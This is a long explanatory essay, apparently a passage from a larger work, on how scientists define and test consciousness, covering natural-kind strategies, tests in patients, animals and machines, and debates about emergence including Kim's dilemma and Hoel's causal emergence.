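Irvine's alternative is to name each phenomenon by the way researchers measure it. They would write about forced-choice sensitivity, confidence and free report, and look for the mechanism behind each. Some familiar kinds of statement would change:

| With the word | Without it | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| D.B. perceived the lines unconsciously. | D.B. could tell how the lines were oriented when he had to choose, and he said he saw nothing. | Whether he had any experience of the lines |
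| Ben was conscious of the shape less often than Ada. | Ben said "seen" less often than Ada, with the same sensitivity. | Whether Ben's experience differed from Ada's or only his way of describing it |
| The patient was unconscious during the operation. | The patient did not respond to commands, had a low complexity index and remembered nothing afterwards. | Whether she felt anything |

The sentences in the middle column are harder to misunderstand, and scientists who disagree about consciousness could all accept them. They are better for many purposes. For example, a researcher who wants to know how people set their threshold for saying "seen" doesn't need the word "conscious".

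Taken strictly, though, the proposal brings back Bridgman's rule of one concept for each procedure, along with the problem Hempel saw in it. Reports on a four-step scale, reports on a 21-step scale, and reports from people who are fined for false alarms would all need different names. Researchers would also lose their reason for comparing the results. In D.B.'s case, for example, forced choice and report conflict only if both are supposed to show whether he saw the lines.

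A milder proposal keeps "access consciousness" and drops only "phenomenal consciousness". Irvine and Sprevak think the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene may hold something like this view. In 2006 he and his colleagues considered whether people in an experiment might have an experience they could not report, and wrote that this "does not seem to be, at this stage, a scientifically addressable question". Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme have tried to address it indirectly. They look for a brain marker that is present whenever people clearly have an experience, then check whether it also appears when people report nothing. If it does, they infer an experience without access. A sceptic can reply that the marker is not specific to experience and that the processing in these cases is unconscious, and nobody has a direct way to show who is right.

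Researchers who drop the phenomenal half lose little in the laboratory, since they couldn't test claims about it on its own. But they may end up studying everything except what made people curious about consciousness. Fleming sees a version of this problem in the article by Seth, Block and Tononi, who contrast consciousness with intelligence. They define intelligence so broadly, as performing functions of any kind, that every capacity a psychologist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence.

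Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* welcomes this outcome. It accepts that people have experiences, and argues only that "consciousness" is not the best concept for describing what minds do. It compares the concept to élan vital, the vital force that some thinkers once used to explain why living things differ from dead ones. Living things do have a sort of vitality, but biologists describe it more usefully by explaining metabolism, growth and reproduction separately.

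Biologists dropped élan vital but kept the word "life". They still don't agree on a definition of life, and they disagree about whether viruses are alive, but this rarely delays work on viruses. They use "life" as a loose label for their field and explain particular things in more exact terms. Researchers could likewise keep "consciousness" as the name of a subject that they divide into sensitivity, confidence, wakefulness and so on. The comparison with life breaks down if someone insists that a question about felt experience remains after all those explanations, because few biologists now think that any such question remains about life.

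Irvine and Sprevak doubt that psychologists could ignore the felt side of consciousness altogether, because people care how their favourite food tastes and how it feels to be punched in the kidneys, and these feelings seem to affect what they do. Even someone who thinks the feelings are illusory has to explain why people are so attached to them. So psychologists would at least have to keep studying what people say and believe about their experiences. They could do this without taking a position on whether those beliefs are true, just as a psychologist who studies children's dreams may need to mention Santa Claus without believing in him.

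That would be enough for many explanations of behaviour, but not for everyone who relies on the word. Anaesthetists often give one drug that stops a patient moving and another that stops her forming memories. If she asks beforehand whether she will be conscious during the operation, the doctor could reply that she will not respond to commands or remember any of it the next day. She could believe this and still want to know whether she will feel the surgery.

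## Could the definition come at the end of the research?

When the patient asks whether she will feel the surgery, scientists can't yet state her question precisely, let alone answer it. Michel thinks this is normal for a young science. According to MIT News, he told *Nature* in November 2026 that definitions "come at the end of the scientific process, not at the beginning", and that consciousness researchers are now "in the thick of it".

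The usual example is water. For thousands of years people used the word for the stuff in rivers, wells and rain without knowing its chemistry, and Aristotle counted it as an element. In the 1780s chemists found that burning hydrogen in oxygen makes water, and that each gram of hydrogen uses about eight grams of oxygen. Many of them wrote the formula as HO for decades, and they settled on H₂O only in the 1860s.

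The discovery let people correct the samples they had started with. Sea water is water with about 35 grams of salt per kilogram. Frost and mist belong in the group although they look nothing like a river, and pure alcohol doesn't, although it looks just like water in a glass. Chemists didn't need every sample to be right at the beginning, only enough of them to find what they had in common.

Philosophers call water a natural kind, a grouping whose members share an underlying nature, so that findings about some carry over to others. A chemist who finds that one pure sample boils at 100 °C at sea level can expect the same of the next. Things that weigh more than a kilogram are not a natural kind, and finding that one of them is a cat is no reason to expect that the others are. If consciousness is a natural kind, researchers can begin with examples such as toothaches and dreams, and define the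 word once they know what the examples share.

When Francis Crick and Christof Koch launched the modern search for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness in 1990, they deliberately left the definition open. They expected findings about the brain to refine the concept, and the refined concept to suggest new experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), Dror, Bergerbest and Salti argue that this plan has not fully succeeded, because researchers drew their examples from people and still can't tell which features of human consciousness are essential to consciousness in general.

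Michel's remark fits the histories of water and temperature, but in both cases the research succeeded. A chemist in 1770 could have said the same about phlogiston, and no definition ever came, because there was no such substance. The remark is a good reason to be patient with a vague word, but it doesn't show that a definition will come.

### Bayne and Shea's strategy

In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, the philosophers Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea discuss what researchers should do in the meantime. They begin by noting that brain measures calibrated on people's reports can never give researchers a reason to overrule a report. Researchers could instead trust a measure on the basis of a theory, but no theory of consciousness has wide support. Or they could replace "consciousness" with something easier to measure, such as the availability of information across the brain, but then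 they may no longer be studying consciousness.

Bayne and Shea take their model from medicine. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from yellow skin, fever and an examination of the abdomen. When they compared cases, they noticed two patterns. One form spread in outbreaks, apparently through faecal contamination. The other took longer to appear and had no obvious chain of infection, and researchers later connected it with blood transfusions. They eventually traced these patterns to different viruses, identifying A and B first and C later. Doctors still treat yellow skin as a rough sign, but a test for the virus takes priority, because gallstones can also turn a person yellow and many people carry hepatitis C for years without symptoms.

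For consciousness, the strategy goes like this:

1. Begin with cases that nearly everyone accepts, such as awake adults who can describe what they see.
2. Collect markers, which are abilities or brain responses that seem to go with consciousness. The obvious ones are verbal report, deliberate control of behaviour and later memory. A less obvious one is learning that one stimulus predicts another, which seems to require awareness of both, or at least to be much easier with it.
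3. Check whether the markers cluster. Do they come and go together as people fall asleep, or as a stimulus becomes harder to see? Do some of them predict others?
4. Look for whatever explains the cluster. It might be a way of processing information, an electrical property of nerve cells, or a shared evolutionary history.
5. Use the explanation to revise the list of markers and the original judgments about who is conscious of what, then repeat the process with more cases.

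Bayne and Shea expect a less tidy result than the discovery that water is H₂O. They count a set of natural properties as a kind if the properties occur together more often than chance would predict, and do so for a single reason. Tigers qualify because they inherited their shared features from the same ancestors, although no one feature makes an animal a tiger. A kind like this can have borderline members, so the strategy might succeed and still leave some creatures neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

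The fifth step is like finding out that a clear liquid isn't water. McKilliam gives an example involving mental images. Some people say they have none, a condition called aphantasia. In people who do report images, imagining a picture affects which of two pictures they see first when each eye is shown a different one. It also affects the size of their pupils. Frightening stories scare them more than they scare people with aphantasia, although frightening pictures affect both groups equally. If someone reports vivid images but shows none of these effects, the best explanation may be that the report is wrong. Researchers would then be correcting a report with markers they had found by relying on reports.

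### One marker and one patient

In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues develop the idea into what they call the iterative natural kind strategy. One marker they discuss, following a command, shows how the strategy would work for an unresponsive patient.

Command following is a promising marker of consciousness because, in healthy adults, following a spoken request goes along with being able to report and remember it, and all three abilities disappear in deep anaesthesia. Absence seizures, brief lapses in which people seem unconscious, seem to be a counterexample, since some people can walk or clench a fist on request during one. Bayne and colleagues reply that it isn't clear these people are fully unconscious, and that they carry out only actions they have practised thousands of times. Researchers can therefore refine the marker by giving more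 weight to unusual instructions, such as imagining a game of tennis.

Now suppose a brain scan indicates that a patient who can't move is imagining tennis on request, but she fails another test. For the second test, researchers play her part of a film and check whether her brain activity resembles that of healthy people following the plot. Either she is unconscious and the tennis result was a fluke, or she is conscious and the film test missed it. Bayne and colleagues recommend weighing these possibilities by how often each test wrongly indicates consciousness and how often it fails to detect it.

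Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2,000 of every 10,000 such patients are conscious, and that 30 per cent of conscious patients pass the tennis test and 50 per cent pass the film test. Among unconscious patients, 1 per cent pass the tennis test by mistake and 5 per cent pass the film test. If errors on the two tests are independent, 300 conscious patients will pass the first test and fail the second, and so will 76 unconscious ones. A patient with these results has about an 80 per cent chance of being conscious. But if the film test detected 95 per cent of conscious patients, only 30 of them would fail it after passing the tennis test, and her chance would drop to 28 per cent.

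Each new result also changes how much researchers should trust the tests. If many patients with this pattern recovered and described the tennis instructions, researchers would conclude that the film test misses more conscious people than they had thought.

The percentages are the weak point, because nobody can count the conscious patients who fail every test. Bayne and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates first in people whose state is not in dispute, then in similar groups, and only later in very different ones. The estimate gets less certain at each step. The arithmetic can't remove that uncertainty, but researchers have to write down their assumptions to do it.

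### Is experience the wrong sort of thing?

Some philosophers think experience can't be treated like water or hepatitis. Peter Carruthers, whom Bayne and Shea quote, says that people have always used "water" for whatever underlying stuff fills the lakes, but that they use words for experience to refer "just to those felt qualities themselves". Philosophers call a concept phenomenal if we apply it to our own experiences by having them. If the concept of consciousness is phenomenal, the objection goes, it can't pick out a natural kind.

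Bayne and Shea answer that a person can mean both the felt quality and the natural kind, if the two are the same thing. They add that people's intentions may not matter much. For example, the people who named the evening star meant to name a star, but they named a planet.

This answers the objection as stated, but experience differs from water. A liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water isn't water if its chemistry is different, whereas a sensation that feels exactly like pain is pain, whatever is going on in the brain, as the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out. Research could therefore show that somebody was wrong to think a lobster was in pain, but never that a state that hurt wasn't pain because it lacked the right nerve activity. The strategy can handle this if the feeling and its underlying nature always occur together. Bayne and Shea acknowledge that they need this condition,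 and say the strategy would then work even if consciousness were non-physical. Where nobody can report a feeling, though, researchers have to assume the link instead of observing it.

Whiteley (2022), in *Kinds and classification in consciousness science*, proposes that scientists introduce a new concept of consciousness that refers to a natural kind. This would avoid the dispute about what the ordinary word means, but it risks the problem that Bayne and Shea find with replacement concepts. Scientists might fully explain what the new concept refers to and still not answer the patient's question about her surgery.

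Another objection is that feeling pain already reveals what pain is, so scientists have no hidden nature to discover. Philip Goff writes that "you know exactly what your pain is" just by attending to it. Bayne and Shea say he could mean that a person in pain experiences everything about how it feels. This is true, but it doesn't teach her any facts about pain's nature, just as being drunk doesn't teach anyone how alcohol acts on nerve cells. He could also mean, more ambitiously, that attending to pain reveals substantial truths about it. Bayne and Shea know of only one such truth that anyone has proposed, that pain is bad, and pain could be both bad and a natural kind.

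### Starting from different places

The philosopher Ian Phillips objects that researchers disagree too much about the markers to get started. One laboratory's first sample of conscious states might differ so much from another's that the two find different clusters. Bayne and Shea reply that nearly everyone accepts verbal report, deliberate action and later memory as markers. They also expect the starting point to matter less as researchers add more markers, because if consciousness is a natural kind, different groups should converge on the same cluster.

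McKilliam doubts that it will, and draws an analogy with Newton's method of solving equations. To solve x² = 4, you guess a value for x and use the slope of the curve at that point to find a better guess. If you start at 1, your next guesses are 2.5, 2.05 and 2.0006, and you quickly get as close to 2 as you like. If you start at −1, you get −2.5, −2.05 and −2.0006. Both calculations work, but they reach different answers because the equation has two.

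Early mistakes in measuring temperature were eventually corrected because there was only one quantity to find. But the brain makes information widely available, monitors itself and combines sensations, and each of these may have its own cluster of markers that overlaps with the others. McKilliam suggests that researchers who trust reports most could end up studying availability or self-monitoring, while those who trust forced-choice tasks could end up studying perception. Researchers already disagree in this way about blindsight. Michel trusts patients' denials of seeing over their forced-choice scores, while Phillips thinks the patients have poor but conscious vision and are reluctant to say they see anything.

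Bayne and Shea point out that researchers from different camps go to the same conferences and publish in the same journals, which suggests their starting points are fairly close. McKilliam reports a reviewer's worry that such habits could also produce agreement for bad reasons, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same possibilities. The blindsight dispute seems to be better evidence than the conferences, and it suggests that the starting points differ on points that matter.

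Waiting for one theory to win might not help either. McKilliam notes that even a successful theory may leave it unclear how to apply it. Information travels widely through a garden snail's nervous system, for example, but global workspace theory doesn't specify whether it travels widely enough to make anything conscious. Rival theories also concern different processes, all of them real, so each can continue to produce good research. Experiments could decide between the theories only in cases where they disagree about whether someone is conscious, and nobody has an independent way to check those cases. Researchers may then reasonably interpret the results using their own theories and end up disagreeing more than before.

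McKilliam hoped the natural-kind strategy could stay neutral between theories, but Davoody Beni (2025) objects that it relies on choosing the best explanation of a cluster, and that people judge explanations using theories they already hold. The objection seems right, though Bayne and colleagues can accept it, since they expect researchers to revise theories and tests in light of each other.

In *Kinds Without Structure Are Blind; Structure Without Kinds Is Empty* (2026), Davoody Beni proposes that researchers also look for relationships that stay the same across rival theories of consciousness. The idea comes from structural realism, the view that when scientists replace a theory, they may discard its account of what things are but keep many of its mathematical relationships. Newton's law, for example, is still a very good approximation after Einstein. Davoody Beni finds the common structure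 in predictive processing, a framework in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts when the predictions are wrong.

This could show the rival camps that they agree about more than they think. But researchers also use predictive processing to explain unconscious perception and movement, so a structure common to all the theories might describe how brains work in general without distinguishing conscious processing from the rest. Something like the clusters would still be needed to make that distinction, as the proposal's title indicates.

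### What would show that consciousness is several kinds, or none?

Irvine thinks the evidence already shows that the word "consciousness" does not refer to a natural kind. Bayne and Shea consider the question open, and accept that their strategy fails if she is right.

If researchers could switch off groups of markers separately, that would be fairly good evidence for several kinds of consciousness. For example, one drug might stop people reporting and remembering pictures but leave them able to combine a picture's colours and shapes, while another did the reverse, and each group of markers might have its own explanation in the brain. The word "consciousness" would then be like "hepatitis", which turned out to cover diseases with different causes.

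If the markers hardly predicted each other, or if every link between two markers had its own explanation, that would be evidence that consciousness is not a natural kind. In that case, finding one marker in a newborn would give researchers no reason to expect the others, and "conscious" would be a category like "weed", whose members need not share any underlying nature.

Deep anaesthesia doesn't distinguish these outcomes well. It removes nearly every marker at once, but that doesn't show that the markers form a kind, just as a power cut stops the fridge, the radio and the lights, which aren't a kind. Small changes in awake people, such as masking a picture, are better evidence because most of the brain carries on as before.

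Even a clear result of two kinds would need interpreting. Both might involve experience, or one might be experience and the other unconscious processing.

*Pluralism within limits*, a preprint, considers a further possibility, that different brain processes can each produce experience. Findings that seem to conflict would then both be correct. The proposal works only if the processes are limited in number and fit into one orderly scheme, and it leaves open how consciousness could then be a single natural kind.

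Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, raises the harder problem that researchers may have misclassified some experiences from the start. If people have experiences that they can't access or report, researchers have been classifying those experiences as unconscious. A cluster based on that classification would track access rather than consciousness, yet would look like a success. Taylor concludes that treating consciousness as a natural kind can't separate it from access. The strategy is supposed to be able to correct the initial classification, but it can correct scattered mistakes more easily than one that runs through all the data.

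### Infants, animals and machines

Bayne and colleagues write that trying to understand consciousness by studying only people may be like trying to understand the chemical elements by studying only copper. But they think researchers have to begin with people and extend their tests to the most similar groups first.

Findings about adults are easiest to extend to infants. Babies lack some features of adult pain, so it is unclear whether they feel pain in the same way. But Bayne and Shea point out that consciousness is unlikely to have one basis in a baby and a different one in the adult she becomes. If researchers found the process that explains why the markers of pain cluster in adults, they could check whether babies have it and learn which features of adult pain aren't necessary for feeling it.

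Researchers studying animals have to decide what counts as similar to an adult human. A newborn baby is much closer by ancestry than an octopus is, but an adult octopus might be closer on some measures of mental ability. Brown, Paul and Birch argue for working on animals in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) replied in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that they weren't sure how much the two groups disagreed.

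McKilliam describes what would be good evidence about consciousness in fish. People can override a response primed by an earlier stimulus and quickly notice when a learned pattern no longer holds, but both abilities seem to depend on seeing the stimulus consciously. If fish had both abilities and, like people, lost them when a mask followed the stimulus, it would be reasonable to think that fish process information in the way that goes with experience in people.

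Researchers may mistake a feature of human consciousness for a feature of all consciousness. Bayne and Shea imagine finding that loops between the thalamus and the cortex resonate in a characteristic way in every conscious mammal. An octopus has no such loops, so checking for this resonance wouldn't help us decide whether it is conscious. Bayne and Shea compare this to the case of nitrogen, which was a gas whenever people came across it. Once chemists understood nitrogen, they could see that it turns liquid when cooled to −196 °C. In the same way, an explanation of the cluster might show that the loops are the mammalian way of doing something that an octopus does differently.

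This partly answers Papineau, who argued that nobody could choose between two features that always occur together in people. If one feature explains the markers and the other is only the way human brains produce it, researchers have a reason to look for the first in a lobster. He could reply that this still assumes consciousness occurs wherever the first feature does, even when it isn't produced the way human brains produce it. Bayne and Shea admit that the strategy might give researchers a good test for mammals but leave them with little idea whether crustaceans are conscious.

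Machines are the hardest case. Following commands is strong evidence of consciousness in an unresponsive patient, but Bayne and colleagues think it implausible to rely on this for AI. If the cluster in humans comes from a way of processing information, researchers could check whether a computer processes information that way. Dung argues in *Consciousness without biology* that an ideal version of the strategy would find some possible AI systems conscious, including ones running on ordinary silicon. If the explanation for the cluster involves something only living things have, the strategy alone can't settle whether a non-living thing could be conscious. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* raises the prior question of whether any one cluster holds together across humans, animals and machines.

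Seth, Block and Tononi took the firmer view in their *Nature* article that researchers should assume by default that AI is not conscious. They argued that consciousness differs from intelligence, that performing the right computations may not be enough for consciousness, and that, according to some theories, consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

Fleming objects to how Seth, Block and Tononi distinguish intelligence from consciousness. Scientists have learned about human consciousness by studying functions such as making information widely available, judging one's own performance and controlling one's actions. Seth, Block and Tononi use "intelligence" so broadly that they would count a machine with all of these functions only as more intelligent. Fleming complains that this rules out conscious AI by argument, before anyone does an experiment. If "intelligence" meant only reasoning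 and solving problems, these functions could count as evidence that the machine is conscious.

The 2024 paper on the natural-kind strategy, which Seth and Fleming both co-wrote, offers a position between theirs. It warns against testing for intelligence but allows researchers to use any ability found to vary with consciousness. Under that rule, a definition can't exclude the evidence, though a marker that works in people may still fail in machines. The other two arguments in the *Nature* article also don't depend on how anyone defines intelligence. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If so, a machine could have every function on Fleming's list and feel nothing. Fleming and Shea regard the role of biology as an empirical question. Fleming finds it arbitrary to suspect that consciousness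 depends on overlooked details of living bodies without suspecting the same of planning and imagination.

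## What does it mean to call consciousness an emergent property?

To call consciousness an emergent property of the brain is to say that a whole brain is conscious although no single nerve cell is, and that consciousness comes from what the cells do together. A researcher who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue and one who thinks it depends only on how a system processes information could both accept this. They could still disagree about nearly everything else, because people use "emergent" for two different ideas.

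George Henry Lewes coined "emergent" in 1875 for cases in which things combine into something unlike any of them. John Stuart Mill had pointed out in 1843 that two chemicals can combine in this way, while two forces acting on a body simply add up. By the 1920s several philosophers, whom historians now call the British emergentists, had extended the idea to all of nature, with life emerging from matter and mind from life. Samuel Alexander (1920) wrote that consciousness belongs to "life-processes of a certain configuration", and many neuroscientists would agree today.

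### Broad's archangel

The philosopher C. D. Broad gave the most careful account of emergence. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) compared a clock with silver chloride. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how it will behave if she knows how its springs and wheels fit together and has learned the laws of mechanics from other objects. Silver chloride seemed different in 1925, because a chemist who knew everything about silver, chlorine and the other compounds of each would still have to examine some silver chloride to learn its properties.

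Broad accepted that a compound's elements and their arrangement fix its properties, since silver and chlorine combined in the right way always give the same substance. He called such a property emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts on their own or in other combinations. A separate law of nature would have to link the arrangement to the property, and chemists could discover that law only by studying samples of the compound.

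Even the simplest deduction of a whole's behaviour from its parts requires some information about how the parts combine. Two taps that can each fill a tank at 10 litres a minute won't necessarily deliver 20 together, because they may share a pipe. Engineers can predict how a clock will behave because physicists have found rules of combination that hold for springs, planets and everything else that moves, but chemists in 1925 had no comparable rules.

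Broad then imagined a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and can see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry works like a clock, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that each molecule contains three hydrogen atoms, and that the gas dissolves in water. He could also predict what ammonia does to the lining of a human nose and to the nerves behind it. But he could not know that it would smell the way it does, or smell at all, unless somebody told him or he smelled it himself. Broad was therefore certain that smell was emergent, though he left open whether chemistry was.

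Chemistry soon turned out to be more like the clock. In 1927 physicists used quantum mechanics to calculate why two hydrogen atoms bond, and chemists now routinely calculate the properties of small molecules that nobody has made. According to the usual history, this ended British emergentism. Hilbert and Sartenaer argue in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* that philosophers' objections had already discredited it. Stephen Pepper objected in 1926 that an emergent property either depends on its base so completely that it adds nothing, or is independent enough to bring back the separate mind that emergentists wanted to avoid. Others complained about Alexander's advice to accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", which sounded like a refusal to explain them. Whichever history is right, quantum chemistry did not solve the archangel's problem of predicting what ammonia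 smells like.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers now call the two ideas strong emergence, which is what Broad was defining, and weak emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level.

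If weakly emergent features are defined as unexpected ones, whether a feature is emergent depends on the observer. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) offers a stricter test, on which a feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules and starting conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation. Bedau's example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of squares that are either live or dead. A dead square comes alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live square survives only if it has two or three live neighbours. These rules contain nothing about movement, yet one pattern of five live squares, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along the diagonal.

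Chalmers considers the glider a clear case of weak emergence, but it barely meets Bedau's test, because anyone who has worked through four steps can predict all the later ones. The R pentomino, another five-square pattern, fits the test much better. It throws out debris and gliders in all directions, and Bedau asked whether it would grow forever. As far as anybody knew, the only way to find out was to run the game, which shows that the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau thought that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps.

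Physics has undisputed examples of emergence. Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, uses a fridge magnet. Its electrons act as tiny magnets, and below about 450 °C enough of them line up to make the whole magnet magnetic. Above that temperature, heat disrupts the alignment and the magnetism disappears. Temperature is another example, since a single molecule doesn't have one. Rizi notes that a gas's temperature also becomes more precisely defined as the gas gets larger, because its random fluctuations, relative to the temperature itself, shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of molecules. They are about 10 per cent for 100 molecules and one part in ten billion for 10²⁰ molecules, the number in a few cubic centimetres of air. Physicists can explain all of this from the behaviour of the parts, so the emergence is weak.

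Strong emergence has no agreed examples. Chalmers believes there is "exactly one clear case", consciousness. He argues that a being like Broad's archangel, if it knew every physical fact and every fact about consciousness, could deduce all the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. If it knew where every molecule in a cell was and how each one moved, it would know whether the cell was dividing, because dividing consists of such movements. His only other candidate comes from certain interpretations of quantum mechanics, in which a measurement changes a particle's state according to a separate law.

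Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then about 25 years old, which suggests that the research programme was not thriving. Backreaction (2020), a physics blog, calls strong emergence incompatible with known physics, because strongly emergent objects would have to behave in ways that the standard model of particle physics rules out. This is a good argument against strongly emergent forces, but not against Chalmers's version, in which experience could accompany brain activity without changing how any particle moves.

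In *Making Sense of Emergence*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1999) explained why consciousness might be the exception. Scientists reduce a property by defining it by what it does, then finding what does it and how. A gene, for example, is whatever passes traits from parents to offspring. Biologists found that DNA does this and worked out how, which left nothing about genes for an extra law to explain. The same method should work for access consciousness, because its definition already describes what it does. If so, access consciousness is weakly emergent at most. Pain is harder, since a description of what pain does seems to leave out the fact that it hurts. Kim thought the emergentists had been wrong about chemistry, though understandably at the time, but were probably right about felt experience.

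Chalmers supports the exception with two thought experiments. A colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still couldn't deduce what seeing red is like. And it seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Physicalists such as Papineau answer that people can think about the same brain state in two ways, through science and through having it, and that we shouldn't expect to deduce one from the other. On that view, the archangel's ignorance comes from his concepts, and the smell of ammonia is nothing beyond the physical. Whether phenomenal consciousness emerges weakly or strongly depends largely on which side is right.

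### Kim's dilemma

If an emergent property is something new, it should make a difference to what happens. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry held that conscious experience does this by directing the flow of nerve impulses, much as a wheel rolling downhill carries its molecules along. Kim doubted that anyone could make sense of this kind of influence for a strongly emergent property.

Suppose you have a toothache and put your hand to your jaw. The pain emerges from brain activity P, and the movement of your hand comes from later brain activity Q. You would naturally say that the pain caused Q. But if P is enough to produce the pain, and the pain is enough to produce Q, then P is enough to produce Q. A neuroscientist could explain the movement from P alone, so the pain seems unnecessary as a cause.

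The same problem arises if the pain causes something other than brain activity, such as relief. Kim argued that the only way to cause a higher-level property is to cause whatever it arises from. A sculptor, for example, can make a block of marble beautiful only by giving it the right shape. So if the pain causes relief, it must do so by changing the brain, and P again competes with it as the cause of that change.

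An emergentist therefore faces a dilemma. If pain has causal powers of its own, it competes with its physical base to cause effects that the base already accounts for. If it has none, it makes no difference to anything, including whether someone goes to the dentist. Kim saw that pain would regain its causal powers if it were reducible to its physical base, but then it would no longer be emergent in Broad's sense.

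The dilemma is not a problem for weakly emergent properties. A one-kilogram vase hits the pavement harder than any of its molecules could, but its weight doesn't compete with the molecules as a cause, because it is their combined weight. Likewise, a magnet really does hold up a shopping list. Sperry's wheel is another example of weak emergence, so it is a poor model for what he wanted to say about consciousness.

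Someone who believes in strong emergence can deny that P is enough to produce Q, and say that new laws take over when matter is organised like a brain. Chalmers finds nothing incoherent in this but knows of no compelling evidence for it, and physiologists have not found nerve cells that depart from ordinary chemistry. Alternatively, they can accept that pain has no effects. But then pain plays no part in making you say "it hurts", which is hard to believe and would undermine the reports on which consciousness science depends. Most people who take the dilemma seriously prefer to give up strong emergence.

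### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who thinks researchers can define consciousness well enough by pointing to it, has tried to give large-scale properties a causal role that scientists can measure. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes a system by listing its possible states and the chance of moving from each state to each of the others. His measure, effective information, then takes four steps:

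1. Put the system into each of its n states equally often.
2. Record where it goes next, and pool the results to get the overall chance of each outcome.
3. For each starting state, calculate how much its own outcomes differ from the pooled ones. If pᵢⱼ is the chance of moving from state i to state j, and qⱼ is the pooled chance of ending in j, the difference is the sum over j of pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ/qⱼ), in bits.
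4. Average these differences over the n starting states.

A state scores zero if starting there makes no difference to what happens next. The average is highest when each state leads to its own unique successor.

A system might have four states, where each of the first three leads at random to one of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself.

| State now | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 2 next | Chance of 3 next | Chance of 4 next |
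|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the system starts in each state equally often, each outcome has a pooled chance of 1/4. States 1, 2 and 3 each score log₂(4/3), about 0.415 bits, and state 4 scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, about 0.81 bits.

Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, A, and calling the fourth state B gives a coarser description in which A always leads to A and B always leads to B. Each pooled chance is 1/2, so each state contributes log₂ 2 to the average and the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information than the detailed one, which Hoel calls causal emergence. The gap widens as the group gets larger. If 999 states move at random among themselves and one stays put, the detailed description has about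 0.01 bits and the grouped one still has 1.

The gain comes from discarding noise. Whether the system is now in state 1 or state 2 makes no difference to its future, so recording this makes a description longer but no more useful. Grouping can also help without noise, when several states always lead to the same next state. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) accounts for both sources by expressing effective information as determinism (how reliably each state leads to its successor) minus degeneracy (how far different states converge on the same successors). Hoel gives an example of six logic gates with no randomness, where grouping raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits.

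Not every grouping helps. If we put states 1 and 2 together and states 3 and 4 together, effective information falls to about 0.08 bits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives an example with four on-off variables, where one way of pairing them raises effective information and another does not. Researchers therefore search for the best grouping, but a high score alone may not be enough. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes how later researchers also required the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a chosen accuracy. The grouping into A and B does well on this, because someone who knows only that the system is in A can forecast its next exact state as well as someone who knows it is in state 2.

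### Aaronson's objection

In 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* that the whole effect is "a normalization issue". Hoel gives the four detailed states equal weight, which puts the system in group A three quarters of the time. But when he scores the grouped description, he puts it in A only half the time. If we keep the weights at three quarters and one quarter, the grouped description also scores about 0.81 bits, and the gain disappears.

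The correction also works in the other direction. If we start the system in state 4 half the time and in each of the others a sixth of the time, the detailed description scores 1 bit. Aaronson gives a general reason why the detailed description can never score lower than the grouped one when the weights are consistent, which is that anyone who knows the exact state can work out its group, but not the other way round.

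Hoel had partly anticipated this. Equal weights work like a randomised trial, in which doctors assign treatments regardless of what patients would have chosen, so that the result reflects the treatment and not people's habits. On his view, a grouped description is a causal model in its own right and should have its own trial. He added that nature sometimes drives a system evenly at the coarser level. Aaronson replied that nature could also drive the system in many other ways.

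*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) rests its defence less on effective information. Comolatti and Hoel accept that average effective information shows no gain under consistent weights, but say that gains remain for single transitions and for other measures of causal strength, of which they examined more than a dozen. One, due to the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the chance of an effect when the cause occurs minus its chance when the cause doesn't. In the four-state system, state 1 leads to state 2 with chance 1/3, and the other states lead there with an average chance of 2/9, so the strength of the transition from 1 to 2 is 1/9. A leads to A with chance 1 and B never does, so the strength of the transition from A to A is 1, however often the system starts in A.

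This answers Aaronson's point about weights, but the two numbers measure different effects. State 1 leads to state 2 only a third of the time but always leads to some state in A, and the detailed table shows both facts. So Aaronson seems right that grouping adds no information, and Hoel seems right that a coarse description can pick out the stronger and simpler cause. That is a good reason to explain a recession by interest rates instead of atoms. But it doesn't support strong emergence, because the grouped table can be calculated from the detailed one by adding up probabilities. A also avoids Kim's dilemma in the ordinary way, because it is nothing more than states 1, 2 and 3.

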